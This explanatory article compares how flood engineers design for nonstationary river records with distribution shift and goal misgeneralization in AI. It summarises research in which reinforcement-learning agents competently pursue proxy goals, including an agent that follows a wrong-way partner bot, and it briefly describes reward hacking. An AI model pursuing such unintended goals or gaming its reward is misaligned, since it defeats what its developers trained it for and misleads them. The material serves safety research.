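# How engineers design for nonstationary environments and what that implies for goal misgeneralization

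## What are nonstationarity, distribution shift and goal misgeneralization?

Nonstationarity is a change over time in the statistical properties of a process, such as the average size of a river's yearly flood or how much those floods vary. It matters to engineers because they use records of past floods to choose the size of dams and levees that have to work for decades. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a related problem called distribution shift, in which people use an AI system in situations that differ from those in its training. This can lead to goal misgeneralization, in which the system stays competent in the new situations but pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

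Water engineers have dealt with unreliable records for much longer than AI developers, and some of their methods don't need a trusted forecast. Whether these methods could help with goal misgeneralization depends on how similar the problems are. The two fields also use similar words for somewhat different things.

### Stationary and nonstationary processes

A stationary process is a random process whose statistical properties do not change over time. *Nonstationary weather and water extremes* (Slater, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) lists these properties as the mean, the variance (how widely values scatter around the mean), the shape of the distribution and the correlation between values at different times. Repeated throws of a fair die are stationary because each face has a one-in-six chance on every throw, even though the results vary.

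A river's floods can vary widely from year to year and still be stationary. For the American River just above Sacramento, California, the flood curve in the National Research Council's *Improving American River Flood Frequency Analyses* (1999) implies that the highest three-day average flow is about 22,000 cubic feet per second in a typical year, and has a 1% chance each year of reaching 185,000 or more. As long as that curve holds, a flood eight times the usual size is rare, but it isn't evidence that the river has changed. *Stationarity is dead* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2008) described stationarity as an "unchanging envelope of variability" and argued that water planners should stop assuming it by default.

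In a nonstationary process, the distribution itself changes over time. The mean may drift, as when pavement slowly covers a river basin or the climate warms, or jump, as when a new reservoir fills upstream. The spread may also grow while the mean stays the same, which brings more extreme years in both directions. These changes are hard to detect in data because stationary series can also drift temporarily. Slater and colleagues warn that what looks like a shift over 30 years may turn out to be a temporary excursion in a 100-year record.

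### From a flood record to a design flood

A design flood is the flood that engineers build a structure to withstand. They commonly specify it by its return period, which is the inverse of its yearly probability, so a 100-year flood has a 1% chance of occurring in any year. The US Geological Survey (USGS) recounts in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* that the federal government adopted the 1% flood in the 1960s as the basis of its flood insurance programme. Officials thought it a fair balance between protecting the public and avoiding overly strict regulation.

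The name "10-year flood" misleads people because it suggests that these floods come at regular intervals. On the Embarras River in Illinois, the 10-year flood is about 31,100 cubic feet per second, based on 98 years of measurements. The gaps between floods above that size ranged from 4 to 28 years and averaged about ten.

For a homeowner the more useful number is the chance of at least one such flood over a long stay. A single year passes without a 100-year flood with probability 0.99. Thirty years in a row pass without one with probability 0.99^30, or about 0.74. The chance of at least one flood is therefore

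1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 0.26,

or 26% over the life of a 30-year mortgage. Over a full century the same sum gives 63%.

This calculation assumes that one year's flood does not affect the next year's and that the chance stays at 1% throughout. If the yearly chance varies, with p₁ for the first year, p₂ for the second and so on, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₃₀). With a chance that climbs evenly from 1% to 2% over the 30 years, the homeowner's risk is about 36%, and a levee built for the first year's 100-year flood protects only against a 50-year flood by the last year.

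The size of the 1% flood has to come from a record, and the American River shows how. The National Research Council committee started from the highest three-day rain flood of each year from 1905 to 1997, corrected for water that upstream reservoirs had held back. It added what historians knew of earlier floods, including a very large one in 1862. It then took logarithms of the flows and fitted a curve called the log-Pearson type III distribution, which USGS's *Guidelines for determining flood flow frequency* trace back to federal guidance of 1967. The fit comes down to three numbers: a mean of 4.3329, a standard deviation of 0.4149 and a slight skew of −0.1. The design flow Q follows from

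log₁₀ Q = mean + K × standard deviation,

where K depends on the skew and on the rarity wanted. For a 1% flood with this skew K is about 2.25, so log₁₀ Q is about 5.27 and Q is about 185,000 cubic feet per second.

That figure is less certain than it looks. The committee's 90% confidence limits run from 131,000 to 257,000, and the National Research Council cautioned that even a century of data is too little to estimate the 1% flood accurately. The US Army Corps of Engineers had estimated 215,000 in 1998 from much the same record. The two estimates barely differ statistically, but under the Corps' number Sacramento's levees no longer counted as protection against the 100-year flood, which brought building restrictions. Those restrictions might have been lifted under the committee's number. The committee thought the evidence was about equal either way.

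Those limits also depend on the assumption that each year's flood is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. The American River's record gives some reason to doubt this. The National Research Council reported that seven annual floods since 1950 had equalled or exceeded the largest one measured before then. Using the whole record gives an analyst more data and less random error, but may average in decades when the risk was different. Using only the recent part makes that less likely, but leaves less data and more random error. The committee found no fully satisfactory way to resolve this tradeoff, and said that the true uncertainty was probably considerably greater than its own statistics indicated.

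### Distribution shift

AI developers also work from a record. During training, software repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside it, in response to examples. Deployment is the use of the system for real work after training and testing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines training and deployment in similar terms. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations the system was trained on and those it meets in deployment.

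A little notation makes the kinds of shift clear. Let x be an input, such as a photograph, and y the right answer, such as "dog". Training examples come from some joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of each pairing of input and answer. A shift has occurred if that distribution is different in deployment. The joint distribution factors in two ways,

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y),

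and the usual classification, set out for example in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), names a shift by the factor that changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the right answer for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images are much darker, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same.

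In label shift, the mix of outcomes, p(y), changes, while each outcome looks the same as before. Suppose a program diagnoses influenza from fever, and 80% of influenza patients have a fever, compared with 10% of other patients. If 5% of the clinic's patients have influenza, a patient with a fever has about a 30% chance of having it. In an epidemic, when 40% of patients have influenza, that chance rises to 84%. The symptoms of the disease haven't changed, but a program that learned the old odds will miss most of the cases.

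In concept shift, the relation between the input and the right answer, p(y|x), changes. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes how, once travel patterns in a city have changed, the same number of vehicles at a junction may lead to quite different traffic over the next few minutes. A traffic signal controller that receives the same count as before then acts on an outdated expectation of the traffic that will follow.

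Other classifications group shifts by cause. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) includes a type called spurious correlation, where two things occur together in the training data without one causing the other, and then stop occurring together. This type matters a good deal for goals, as the next part explains.

Nonstationarity is a change in one process over time, while distribution shift is a mismatch between two sets of situations. Distribution shift can occur even when the world hasn't changed, for example when developers train a system on photographs taken by day and it is then used at night. But a nonstationary world tends to produce distribution shift for any system that stays in use long enough without retraining.

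### Reward, policy and the wrong goal

Much of the research on goal misgeneralization concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding desirable behaviour and penalising undesirable behaviour. The system, called an agent, acts in an environment. At each step, the developers' program assigns a number, the reward, based on the situation, the action and the result. The agent chooses actions according to a rule called the policy, which training changes to increase the total reward.

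Developers write a reward function but deploy a separate object, the policy, and no step in training copies the reward function into it. Training favours any policy that scores well in the training situations, whatever that policy would do elsewhere.

In an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), an agent moved through a simulated three-dimensional world with obstacles and coloured spheres. It had to visit the spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing reward for each wrong one. During training it was accompanied by a bot that always took the correct route, and the agent learned to follow the bot closely. The researchers then changed the conditions in two ways.

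When researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing sensible. This is capability misgeneralization, because the agent lost its skill. When they instead swapped the partner bot for one that always took a wrong route, the agent steered around obstacles as well as before but followed the bot from one wrong sphere to the next, even though it could observe that its rewards were getting steadily worse. This is goal misgeneralization, because the agent could still navigate but used that skill to pursue the wrong goal. It ended with a score well below zero, whereas an agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

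The intended goal is what the designers want the system to pursue, which in this example is visiting the spheres in the right order. A proxy goal, such as following the partner, calls for nearly the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere. The wrong-way partner creates a distinguishing situation, where the two goals call for different behaviour. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system keeps its capabilities in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though training rewarded the intended one.

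Researchers define goal misgeneralization in slightly different ways. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that earns little reward because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". The paper's best-known example is an agent that ran to the end of a video-game level and ignored the coin it was supposed to collect. The formal definition compares how probable the agent's path would be if it were optimizing some reward with how probable it would be if the agent were a device following a rule without any goal. If the goal-directed explanation fits better on average and the reward is low, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that this leaves "low reward" without a formal definition.

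Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to perform the task well. This seems the better definition for a designer, since it excludes cases in which the agent could not have done the right thing anyway. It also doesn't depend on inner desires, because it treats a goal as a task that the agent's behaviour can be seen as solving.

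Goal misgeneralization differs from reward misspecification because it can occur even when the reward is correct. If the developers had rewarded the agent for staying close to its partner, following the partner to the wrong spheres would have been what they trained it to do, and the fault would lie in their reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes the resulting failure, reward hacking, as high performance on a flawed proxy for the true reward but poor performance on the true reward. In the actual experiment, the reward was correct, but a policy of following the partner behaved the same as a policy of visiting the correct spheres while the partner was reliable, so both earned the same reward.

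Other kinds of training leave the same gap even when the feedback is correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a system whose training labels are always right. The system may learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. As long as the engineer makes no mistakes, the training data cannot show which it learned.

### What a designer can infer from a record

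Designers of levees and designers of agents both have to decide what they can infer from a record that may not represent the future. *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026) distinguishes between P, the distribution that historical data describe, and Q, the distribution that will apply when the decision is used. Its example is a shop ordering stock. If running short costs nine times as much per item as having one left over, the shop should order the quantity that demand stays below 90% of the time. If it estimates that quantity from past sales and demand has since risen, it will order too little. A design flood is a similar threshold, the flow that 99% of years stay below, and an engineer who estimates it from an old record will build too low if floods have since grown.

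For an AI developer, the record consists of the training situations and the agent's behaviour in them. An agent that did the right thing in those situations may still have been pursuing the wrong goal. This problem differs from the overtopping of a levee, which more height would have prevented. A misgeneralizing agent is still capable, so making it more capable may do harm. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans ahead using a model of how the world works and a model of what is rewarding. Improving its model of the world would probably make it less clumsy in new conditions, but if its model of reward is biased, the same improvement could make it better at reaching the wrong goal.

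## Is stationarity dead, and what do hydrologists disagree about?

A record of past floods helps an engineer design a structure only if some of the patterns in it will persist for the structure's lifetime. Water engineers have traditionally assumed stationarity, meaning that the whole probability distribution of floods will stay the same. In 2008, Milly and six other hydrologists and climate scientists argued in *Science* that human-caused climate change had made this a bad default assumption. Over the next seven years, other hydrologists replied that stationarity was alive, undead or immortal, and Milly's group responded in 2015.

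These writers all agree that nature changes. They disagree about whether a changing climate is a good enough reason for an engineer to replace a fixed distribution with one that changes over time, and about what the engineer has to know before doing so.

### The case against the default

Milly and colleagues recognised that people had long altered rivers with dams, drains and pavement. Planners had ways to correct their figures for these changes, and they treated natural shifts in climate as small enough to ignore. The group thought human-caused warming was too large and too widespread for either approach. Warmer air carries more water vapour, which brings more rain, and possibly more flooding, to places where winds gather it. The subtropical dry belt appeared to be spreading towards the poles, which reduces river flow in some regions. Even deep cuts in emissions would not restore the old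 conditions, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time and the Earth responds to it slowly.

The group acknowledged that attempts to find a recent worldwide change in flood frequency had given unclear results. It relied more on climate models than on flood records. The models had recently reproduced the global pattern of past trends in yearly streamflow, and their projections for the coming decades went beyond the range of past behaviour. The group's map of projected mid-century runoff used twelve models and coloured a country only if at least eight agreed on the direction of change.

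Many planners thought such projections too vague and unreliable to use. Milly and colleagues argued that science no longer supported this view, and noted that the world spends over half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure. They wanted engineers to use probability models whose distributions change over time, and to fit them to historical records, traces of older floods and the output of several climate models. They called this a daunting challenge and did not offer a finished method.

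### Does stationarity belong to rivers or to models?

In the mathematics that Andrey Kolmogorov and Aleksandr Khinchin developed in the 1930s, stationarity is a property of a stochastic process, a collection of random variables, one for each moment. A river has only one history, so nobody can observe the distribution it came from. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, conclude that stationarity and nonstationarity are properties of models. On this view, real rivers keep changing but are neither stationary nor nonstationary.

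*Climate is changing, everything is flowing, stationarity is immortal*, by Koutsoyiannis and Montanari, uses a computer-generated series to show that a stationary process can look nonstationary. The program draws a level from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, keeps it for a random time that averages 50 steps, and then draws a new one. At each step it adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. These rules never change, so the process is stationary. In the series it produced, the values scatter around 1.8 for the first 70 steps, jump to about 3.5, and drop part of the way back around step 120. Many analysts who had only the first 150 values would fit a separate distribution to each period and call the series nonstationary.

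Not all the critics share this philosophy. In *Stationarity*, Lins and Cohn (2011), hydrologists at the US Geological Survey, also defend the traditional approach, but they do so for practical reasons. In an earlier version of the paper, published in *Workshop on Nonstationarity, Hydrologic Frequency Analysis, and Water Management*, edited by Olsen, Kiang and Waskom (2010), they call nonstationarity a characteristic of the natural world. But climate has long-term persistence, meaning that values far apart in time remain correlated, so even a stationary series can wander from its average for decades. Unless a change is dramatic, analysts can hardly tell from the data whether a series is stationary. When a process is poorly understood, Lins and Cohn would rather use a simple model with familiar flaws than a sophisticated one that may not match reality.

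Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015), in *On Critiques of 'Stationarity is Dead'*, accept that stationarity is a property of stochastic processes. They say "Stationarity is Dead" was shorthand for the claim that hydrologists describing this century's rivers will generally need to consider nonstationarity. This is a small concession, because the choice of model still affects how high engineers build a levee.

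They make the claim precise with a simple formula,

Z(t) = a(t) + b(t) z(t),

where Z is something an engineer designs for, such as the year's largest flood. The random part, z, represents the year's luck and can be stationary. The functions a and b set the level and the spread, and human influence may change them. If a rises, Z is nonstationary even though z is not.

This also answers the objection of Matalas (2012), in *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity*, that almost every hydrological series has a stationary random component. Milly and colleagues agree that it does, but they had denied that Z is stationary, and a levee has to hold back Z. Matalas also argues that a trend cannot continue forever, so a river may settle around a new average, and that water systems have enough slack to cope with conditions they were not designed for. The first argument is of little use to an engineer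 whose structure has to last 50 years if the trend lasts for 80. The second matters more, but Matalas claims it with confidence only for relatively short periods.

### The random-mean example

The critics' best-known argument is a short piece of algebra in Montanari and Koutsoyiannis's *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards* (2014). It addresses the intuition that a process must be nonstationary if the average flood changes unpredictably from year to year.

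Take a random process X whose values are independent, with mean μ and standard deviation σ_X. Now let the mean itself be random. Each year, replace μ with a fresh draw from another normal distribution, with mean μ_Z and standard deviation σ_Z. Call the result Y. Its mean is μ_Z. Because the two sources of randomness are independent, their variances add, so

standard deviation of Y = √(σ_X² + σ_Z²).

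Neither number depends on the year, so Y is stationary, with a wider spread than X. If σ_X is 0.2 and σ_Z is 0.5, as in the computer series, the variance rises from 0.04 to 0.29 and the standard deviation from 0.2 to about 0.54.

The algebra is right, and it shows that an unpredictable mean does not by itself make a process nonstationary. It also explains why the critics consider careless talk of nonstationarity dangerous. An analyst who treats the changing level of the computer series as a known function of time has to explain only the noise, which has a variance of 0.04. If the analyst treats the level as random, they have to allow for the full variance, which was 0.38 in the series that Koutsoyiannis and Montanari generated, nearly ten times as much. (It exceeds the 0.29 in the recipe probably because 1,000 steps contain only about 20 separate levels, so one extreme level has a large effect.)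 Koutsoyiannis (2011), in *Hurst-Kolmogorov dynamics and uncertainty*, therefore denies that the argument is only about words.

Suppose an engineer at step 60 of the series wants a wall that only 1% of values will exceed. If the engineer treats the current level of 1.8 as known and permanent, the wall should be 1.8 + 2.33 × 0.2, or about 2.27, high. The stationary model gives 2 + 2.33 × 0.54, or about 3.25. Ten steps later the level jumps to 3.5, and almost every value exceeds the lower wall.

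But about nine values in ten exceed the higher wall too. The 1% rate was correct as an average over a very long time, most of it at levels where overtopping is nearly impossible, so it is of little use for estimating the risk while the level stays high. This problem doesn't appear in the original algebra because the mean there is redrawn every year.

Koutsoyiannis and Montanari's answer is to condition on what has happened recently, which means using the model's dependence over time to update the forecast. In the computer series, the chance that the current level has not yet changed after t steps is e^(−t/50). Once it has changed, the expected level is 2. If the level is now 3.5, the expected value t steps ahead is therefore

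2 + 1.5 e^(−t/50).

This forecast is about 3.2 after 10 steps, 2.6 after 50 and 2.1 after 150, so it changes with time although the model is stationary. An engineer could use the local average for a temporary structure and something close to the global average for one that has to last for centuries. Many structures have lifetimes in between, and for them the result depends heavily on how long a high level lasts, which a short record can't establish.

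The argument also requires the random mean to have fixed statistics. If the average flood instead follows a random walk, moving up or down by a random amount each year, the variance after t years is σ_X² + t s², where s is the standard deviation of one year's step. With σ_X = 0.2 and s = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.5 after 25 years and 1.0 after 100. This process is nonstationary even though nobody can predict which way the average will go. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari include the condition in their derivation, but Montanari and Koutsoyiannis omit it when they summarize that unpredictable changes "result in a stationary approach". The example therefore shows only that rivers would remain stationary under climate change if the shifts in level came from a distribution that stays the same, and human-caused warming is a reason to doubt that.

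In the workshop volume that Olsen and colleagues edited, Koutsoyiannis discusses the Boeoticos Kephisos, one of the rivers that supply Athens. Its yearly runoff showed a clear downward trend up to 1987, and rainfall in the basin had fallen as well. During a seven-year drought from 1988 to 1994, runoff averaged only 44% of its earlier level. Koutsoyiannis describes the whole history as a stationary process with strong long-term persistence. He argues that both a fitted trend and a stationary model without this persistence would have understated the uncertainty. The drought is evidence against any model that treats the years as independent draws from a fixed distribution, but it doesn't show whether the cause was persistence or a drying climate, since either could produce a run of dry years.

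### Does an engineer have to know how the odds will change?

Both sides accept the formal point that if the mean of a process changes over time, it is a deterministic function of time. The mean at a given time is an average over everything that could happen then, so it is a number and not a random quantity. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis conclude that an engineer may use a nonstationary model only after using logic, mathematics or physics to find a deterministic relationship that explains the change, and confirming it with data. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari add that these data must not have been used to build the model.

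They do think some changes justify a nonstationary model, such as past growth in the paved share of a basin, if an engineer knows how it grew, or the future effects of a planned dam. Where a past change will persist, they prefer to adjust the old data to present conditions and then use a stationary model. The National Research Council's committee did something similar for the American River when it corrected the flood record for water that reservoirs had held back.

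The weak step in their argument is the inference that if the mean is a function of time, the engineer knows this function. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis themselves describe the statistics of a process as "typically unknown constants". Engineers estimate these constants with wide margins of error and use the estimates anyway. In principle they could treat an unknown function the same way, by considering many possible functions and giving more weight to the plausible ones. Milly and colleagues propose roughly this, with the climate part of the model combining a deterministic component from projections and a random component for the projections' errors.

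The critics' requirement makes more sense as practical advice. An engineer can estimate a constant from a long record, and the estimate improves as the record grows. The past values of a function don't determine its future values unless someone assumes a form for it, such as a straight line. Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, tested the effect of this assumption by adding confidence intervals to the estimates from three published nonstationary flood analyses, for Little Sugar Creek in North Carolina, the Red River of the North, and Assunpink Creek in New Jersey. Using a nonstationary model means assuming that its form will hold for the structure's entire design life. When analysts had chosen the form by fitting it to the record, the choice added uncertainty, and the resulting models could be no more credible or accurate than stationary ones. A badly chosen form could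 also give physically inconsistent results.

Serinaldi and Kilsby therefore recommend keeping a stationary model where the form of the change is uncertain, with error margins that allow for persistence. In *Untenable nonstationarity*, they later extended the criticism to trend tests, arguing that rivers are too complex for easy deterministic explanations. Their results are strong evidence against extending a fitted line decades into the future, but weaker evidence against the position of Milly and colleagues, who say they never proposed to identify a nonstationary model from historical observations alone.

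### When does less bias repay the added variance?

Montanari and Koutsoyiannis also treat the choice between stationary and nonstationary models as ordinary model selection. The average squared error of an estimate is its bias squared plus its variance, where bias is error in the same direction every time and variance is scatter from one sample to another. A stationary model is biased if the odds are changing. A nonstationary model can remove this bias, but it has more parameters to estimate from the same record, so its variance is larger. Unreliable estimates can also make a structure more expensive, which may prevent it from being built.

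A simple case shows the size of the tradeoff. Suppose that yearly values scatter independently around a mean with standard deviation σ, and that the mean rises by b each year. An engineer with n years of data wants to know the mean in a future year, d years after the middle of the record. Using the plain average of the record gives an average squared error of

σ²/n + b²d².

The second term is the squared bias. Fitting a straight line removes it but adds variance, because a small error in the slope grows with distance. For a record of reasonable length the error is close to

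σ²/n + 12σ²d²/n³.

The line is better if b is greater than σ√(12/n³). With 50 years of data, this threshold is a rise of about 0.01σ a year, or half a standard deviation over the whole record. The distance d cancels out, so the threshold is the same for near and distant years.

The size of the error depends on how far ahead the estimate is. Fifty years after a 50-year record ends, the fitted line has a standard error of about 0.75σ, compared with 0.14σ for the plain average. If the true rise is 0.005σ a year, the plain average is biased by about 0.38σ and is still the better choice. If the rise is 0.02σ a year, the bias is 1.5σ and the line is much better.

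This threshold equals one standard error of the slope, whereas a conventional significance test usually requires about two. A trend can therefore be worth including in a design before a test would detect it. But real records are less favourable than this example. Persistence makes the slope less certain, the true change may not be linear, and engineers need to estimate rare floods, which are much harder to estimate than the mean. Even with a stationary curve, 93 years of data from the American River left the 1% flood uncertain by about a factor of two.

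Milly and colleagues accept that more parameters increase variance, but they reply that the uncertainty from climate change exists whether or not the model includes it. Leaving it out narrows an engineer's error margins without changing the floods the structure will face.

### May climate projections supply the trend?

If the flood record is too short to reveal the trend, hydrologists have to estimate it from other sources. Milly and colleagues would combine climate theory, climate models, data and expert opinion. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis object that this helps only if the projections are reliable. A bad projection adds bias as well as variance, and a stationary model may then be the better choice.

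A projection can be inaccurate and still be better than assuming no change. Suppose that floods will grow by 10% over the life of a levee. An engineer who ignores the change is off by 10%, so any projection between 0 and 20% is an improvement. A projection of 25% overshoots too far and a projection of a 5% decline gets the direction wrong, so both are worse than none. In general, using a projection reduces the average squared error if its typical error is smaller than the change itself.

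It is hard to say how often climate projections pass this test for floods on a particular river. Milly and colleagues concede much of what the critics say about validation. They acknowledge that climate models disagree widely, share biases and leave some processes unresolved, and they treat the models' output as samples of possible futures rather than predictions. Hydrologists can check their methods for urbanisation by applying them to other basins or to past data, but they have no second Earth on which to check climate projections.

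The group argues that this is no reason for engineers to leave the change out. Reliability is a matter of degree, and no model is perfectly reliable, even for urbanisation. Physics gives reason to expect an effect that grows over the decades a structure has to last, even where it is still too small to distinguish from natural variation, so an engineer who waits for proof risks missing a real trend. Engineers can also use extreme projections, even without probabilities attached, to find out what would make a system fail.

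Milly and colleagues also argue that the critics implicitly accept nonstationarity. Lins and Cohn allow that engineers might want to recognise extra uncertainty from human influence on the climate, and Koutsoyiannis and Montanari advise "admitting stationarity (and larger uncertainty)" when nobody can make credible predictions. Milly and colleagues reply that if the spread is larger in the future than it was in the past, the variance has changed over time, which is nonstationarity by definition.

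The reply works well against Lins and Cohn, who describe an uncertainty that past data didn't contain. It works less well against Koutsoyiannis and Montanari, who use "larger" to compare a stationary model with a nonstationary one, as in 0.29 against 0.04, and apply the larger figure to both past and future. But they still have to estimate that figure. If they estimate it from the past and warming brings shifts larger than any in the record, the estimate will be too small.

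### What both sides accept

By 2015 the two sides agreed on several points. Both said that a forecast needs something invariant, meaning something that will be the same in the future as it was in the past. In a deterministic model this might be the conservation of mass or energy. In a stochastic model it is a set of statistics, either of the floods themselves or of what remains after the engineer has removed a trend. Both sides rejected designs based on a single deterministic climate projection. Milly and colleagues even shared the worry that abandoning familiar methods for untested ones could lead to gross overdesign or catastrophic failures, and said that no suitable successor to stationarity had yet emerged.

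They also agreed about data. When hydrologists assumed the climate was stationary, they sometimes moved stream gauges to cover more locations. Milly and colleagues considered unbroken records essential if the climate might change. In *A perspective on nonstationarity and water management* (2011), Hirsch, one of the 2008 group, found both rising and falling trends in annual floods, with strong regional clusters of each, and called for repeated analysis as the records grow. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis likewise wanted hydrologists to share data, find gaps in it and improve monitoring.

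The two sides still disagreed about whether engineers should assume stationarity by default. Milly and colleagues thought the physics was strong enough that planners should expect change and try to estimate it. The critics thought that each nonstationary model needed its own justification, and that an engineer without one should keep the stationary model and use wider safety margins. The critics are more convincing when a short record is the only evidence for a trend, while Milly and colleagues are more convincing when there is an independent physical reason to expect change in a known direction.

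An engineer who knows that the environment is changing therefore still has to choose how to design for it. If the basin has been partly paved over, the engineer can adjust the old record and keep using a fixed distribution. If upstream construction will follow a known schedule, a model in which the odds of a flood change over time is suitable. If the climate may shift the average flood by an unknown amount, the engineer has to choose between projecting a trend, widening the distribution and using a method that doesn't depend on probabilities. Engineers who agree that the river is changing can make different choices here and design levees of quite different heights.

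Another reason for agencies to switch slowly is that their methods have to be understood, accepted and consistent across the country. Jerry Webb of the US Army Corps of Engineers made this point at the 2010 workshop, while also saying that no applied hydrologist had ever believed in true stationarity. A group then revising the federal flood guidelines did not plan to add nonstationarity to them.

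### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The abstract of *A generalized design flood estimation framework under stationary and non-stationary scenarios* (2025), which the US Geological Survey posted in October 2025, refers to the "ever-ongoing debate over the death of stationarity". The paper proposes one framework for both cases. Builders need a single design flood for the whole planning period, but according to the abstract, existing nonstationary methods either give a different flood estimate for each year or have no simple formula for that single value.

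*Doing flood frequency hydrology in a non-stationary climate* (2026), a European Geosciences Union blog post, agrees with Milly and colleagues that climate change undermines the stationarity assumption. It also describes ways to get more information from limited records by adding historical floods, borrowing data from similar basins nearby and counting different types of flood separately.

Calvani and Perona (2026), in *Return period analysis of weakly non-stationary processes with trends*, begin with the two slogans, "dead" and "immortal", and look for a position between them. They suggest that many observed changes are temporary and that the process may be stationary in the long run. Their practical difficulty is that a changing process has no single yearly probability to invert, so the usual formula for the return period no longer applies. One replacement is the average wait until the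 next flood above a given size,

T = 1 + (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + …,

where p₁ is the chance in the first year, p₂ the chance in the second, and so on. If the chance stays at 1%, the sum is 100 years, as before. If it starts at 1% and rises steadily enough to reach 2% in the thirtieth year, and then keeps rising at the same rate, the average wait is only about 46 years.

This sum can be slow to compute in realistic cases. Calvani and Perona define a process as weakly nonstationary if its return period changes by no more than a set amount over a given time, and derive the largest trends that satisfy this condition. Within these limits, engineers can extend the simpler stationary formula, with an error of about 5% for the best parameters tested. The method makes the calculation easier for engineers who already have a trend, but they can't use it to determine whether a trend in the record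 will continue.

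## How soon can a change in the environment be detected?

An engineer who suspects that a river's floods are growing can test the record for a trend. Usually, they fit a straight line to the yearly floods and calculate how often chance would produce a slope at least as steep if there were no trend. If that probability, the p-value, is below a chosen limit, usually 5%, they report a trend. Floods vary so much from year to year that the test may need 60 years or more of data to detect a change that matters, and engineers usually have to choose the height of a levee long before then.

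### False alarms and missed trends

An analyst can report a trend that doesn't exist, called a false alarm or type I error, or fail to report one that does, called a missed trend or type II error. The 5% limit controls only false alarms. The chance of finding a trend that does exist, called the power of the test, depends on how steep the trend is, how much the floods vary around it and how long the record is.

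Vogel, Rosner and Kirshen (2013), in *Likelihood of societal preparedness for global change*, describe what these errors mean for flood protection. A false alarm leads a society to spend money on infrastructure it doesn't need, while a missed trend leaves it with inadequate defences and major flood damage, which is often much more expensive. Yet all the trend studies they reviewed took "no trend" as the starting hypothesis, most used the 5% limit, and little of this literature considered power.

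Milly and colleagues took up this argument in their 2015 reply to critics who thought stationarity should remain the default. They thought natural variability might still be hiding the effect of warming, in which case an analyst would probably find no significant trend even if there was one. This makes missed trends the main concern, but only because physics provides evidence for a trend that doesn't depend on the record. When there is no independent reason to expect a change, false alarms deserve more weight.

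### The power of a trend test

As a simple case, suppose yearly values vary independently around a mean with standard deviation s, and the mean rises by 0.5s every 30 years, or s/60 a year. If the values are logarithms of flood sizes and s is 0.4149, as on the American River, the typical flood grows by about 60% in 30 years.

With n years of data, the standard error of the fitted slope is about s√(12/n³). The true slope divided by this standard error is

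(s/60) / (s√(12/n³)) = √(n³/12) / 60,

which is 0.79 after 30 years, 2.24 after 60 and 4.81 after 100. A two-sided 5% test reports a trend if the fitted slope is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. After 30 years, the fitted slope therefore has to come out at least 1.17 standard errors above its true value, and the chance of this is about 12%. After 60 years the chance of finding the trend is 61%, and after 100 years it is nearly 100%.

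A negative result after 30 years is therefore only weak evidence against a trend. An engineer who gave this trend a 50% probability before the test should still give it about 48% afterwards. After 60 years without a significant result, the figure would be about 29%.

Gentler trends take longer to detect, but in this example halving the slope less than doubles the time. Detecting the original trend with 80% probability takes about 70 years, and detecting a trend half as steep takes about 110.

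Vogel and colleagues use an equivalent formula based on the correlation ρ between the floods and whatever the analyst uses to explain them. For a one-sided test, which looks only for a rise, the chance of missing the trend is

β = P(T ≤ t − √n · ρ/√(1 − ρ²)),

where T follows Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom and t is the value the test requires. In the 30-year example ρ is only about 0.14, so the trend accounts for about 2% of the variation in floods. Looking only for a rise improves the chance of finding it from 12% to just under 20%.

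The formula implies that analysts can reduce both kinds of error only by waiting for more data or by explaining more of the variation. They might explain more of it by using a physical cause, such as the paved share of the basin or the concentration of carbon dioxide, as the predictor instead of the calendar year. Changing the test's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If an agency prepared for a trend whenever the fitted slope was positive, it would miss the trend in the example about 21% of the time after 30 years, but would prepare needlessly in half of the cases without a trend.

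Vogel and colleagues also discuss a proposal by the climate scientist Kevin Trenberth to reverse the null hypothesis, so that analysts assume a trend until the data rule it out. This would put the burden of proof on those who want to build for the old conditions. But a 30-year record contains no more information under the reversed test. If an agency assumed the trend in the example and tested it at the 5% level, it would keep preparing for the trend about 80% of the time even if there were none. Someone would also have to decide how large a trend to assume.

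### Why persistence delays detection

These calculations assume that each year's flood is independent of the last. With long-term persistence, flood sizes can drift for decades even on a stationary river. Analysts who ignore this get too many false alarms, but allowing for it means they need stronger evidence before reporting a trend and so miss more real ones.

The Hurst exponent, H, measures this kind of persistence. It is 0.5 for independent values and approaches 1 as swings become longer and larger. In a standard model of persistence called fractional Gaussian noise, the standard error of the slope is about

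s √(36(1 − H)/(1 + H)) × n^(H − 2).

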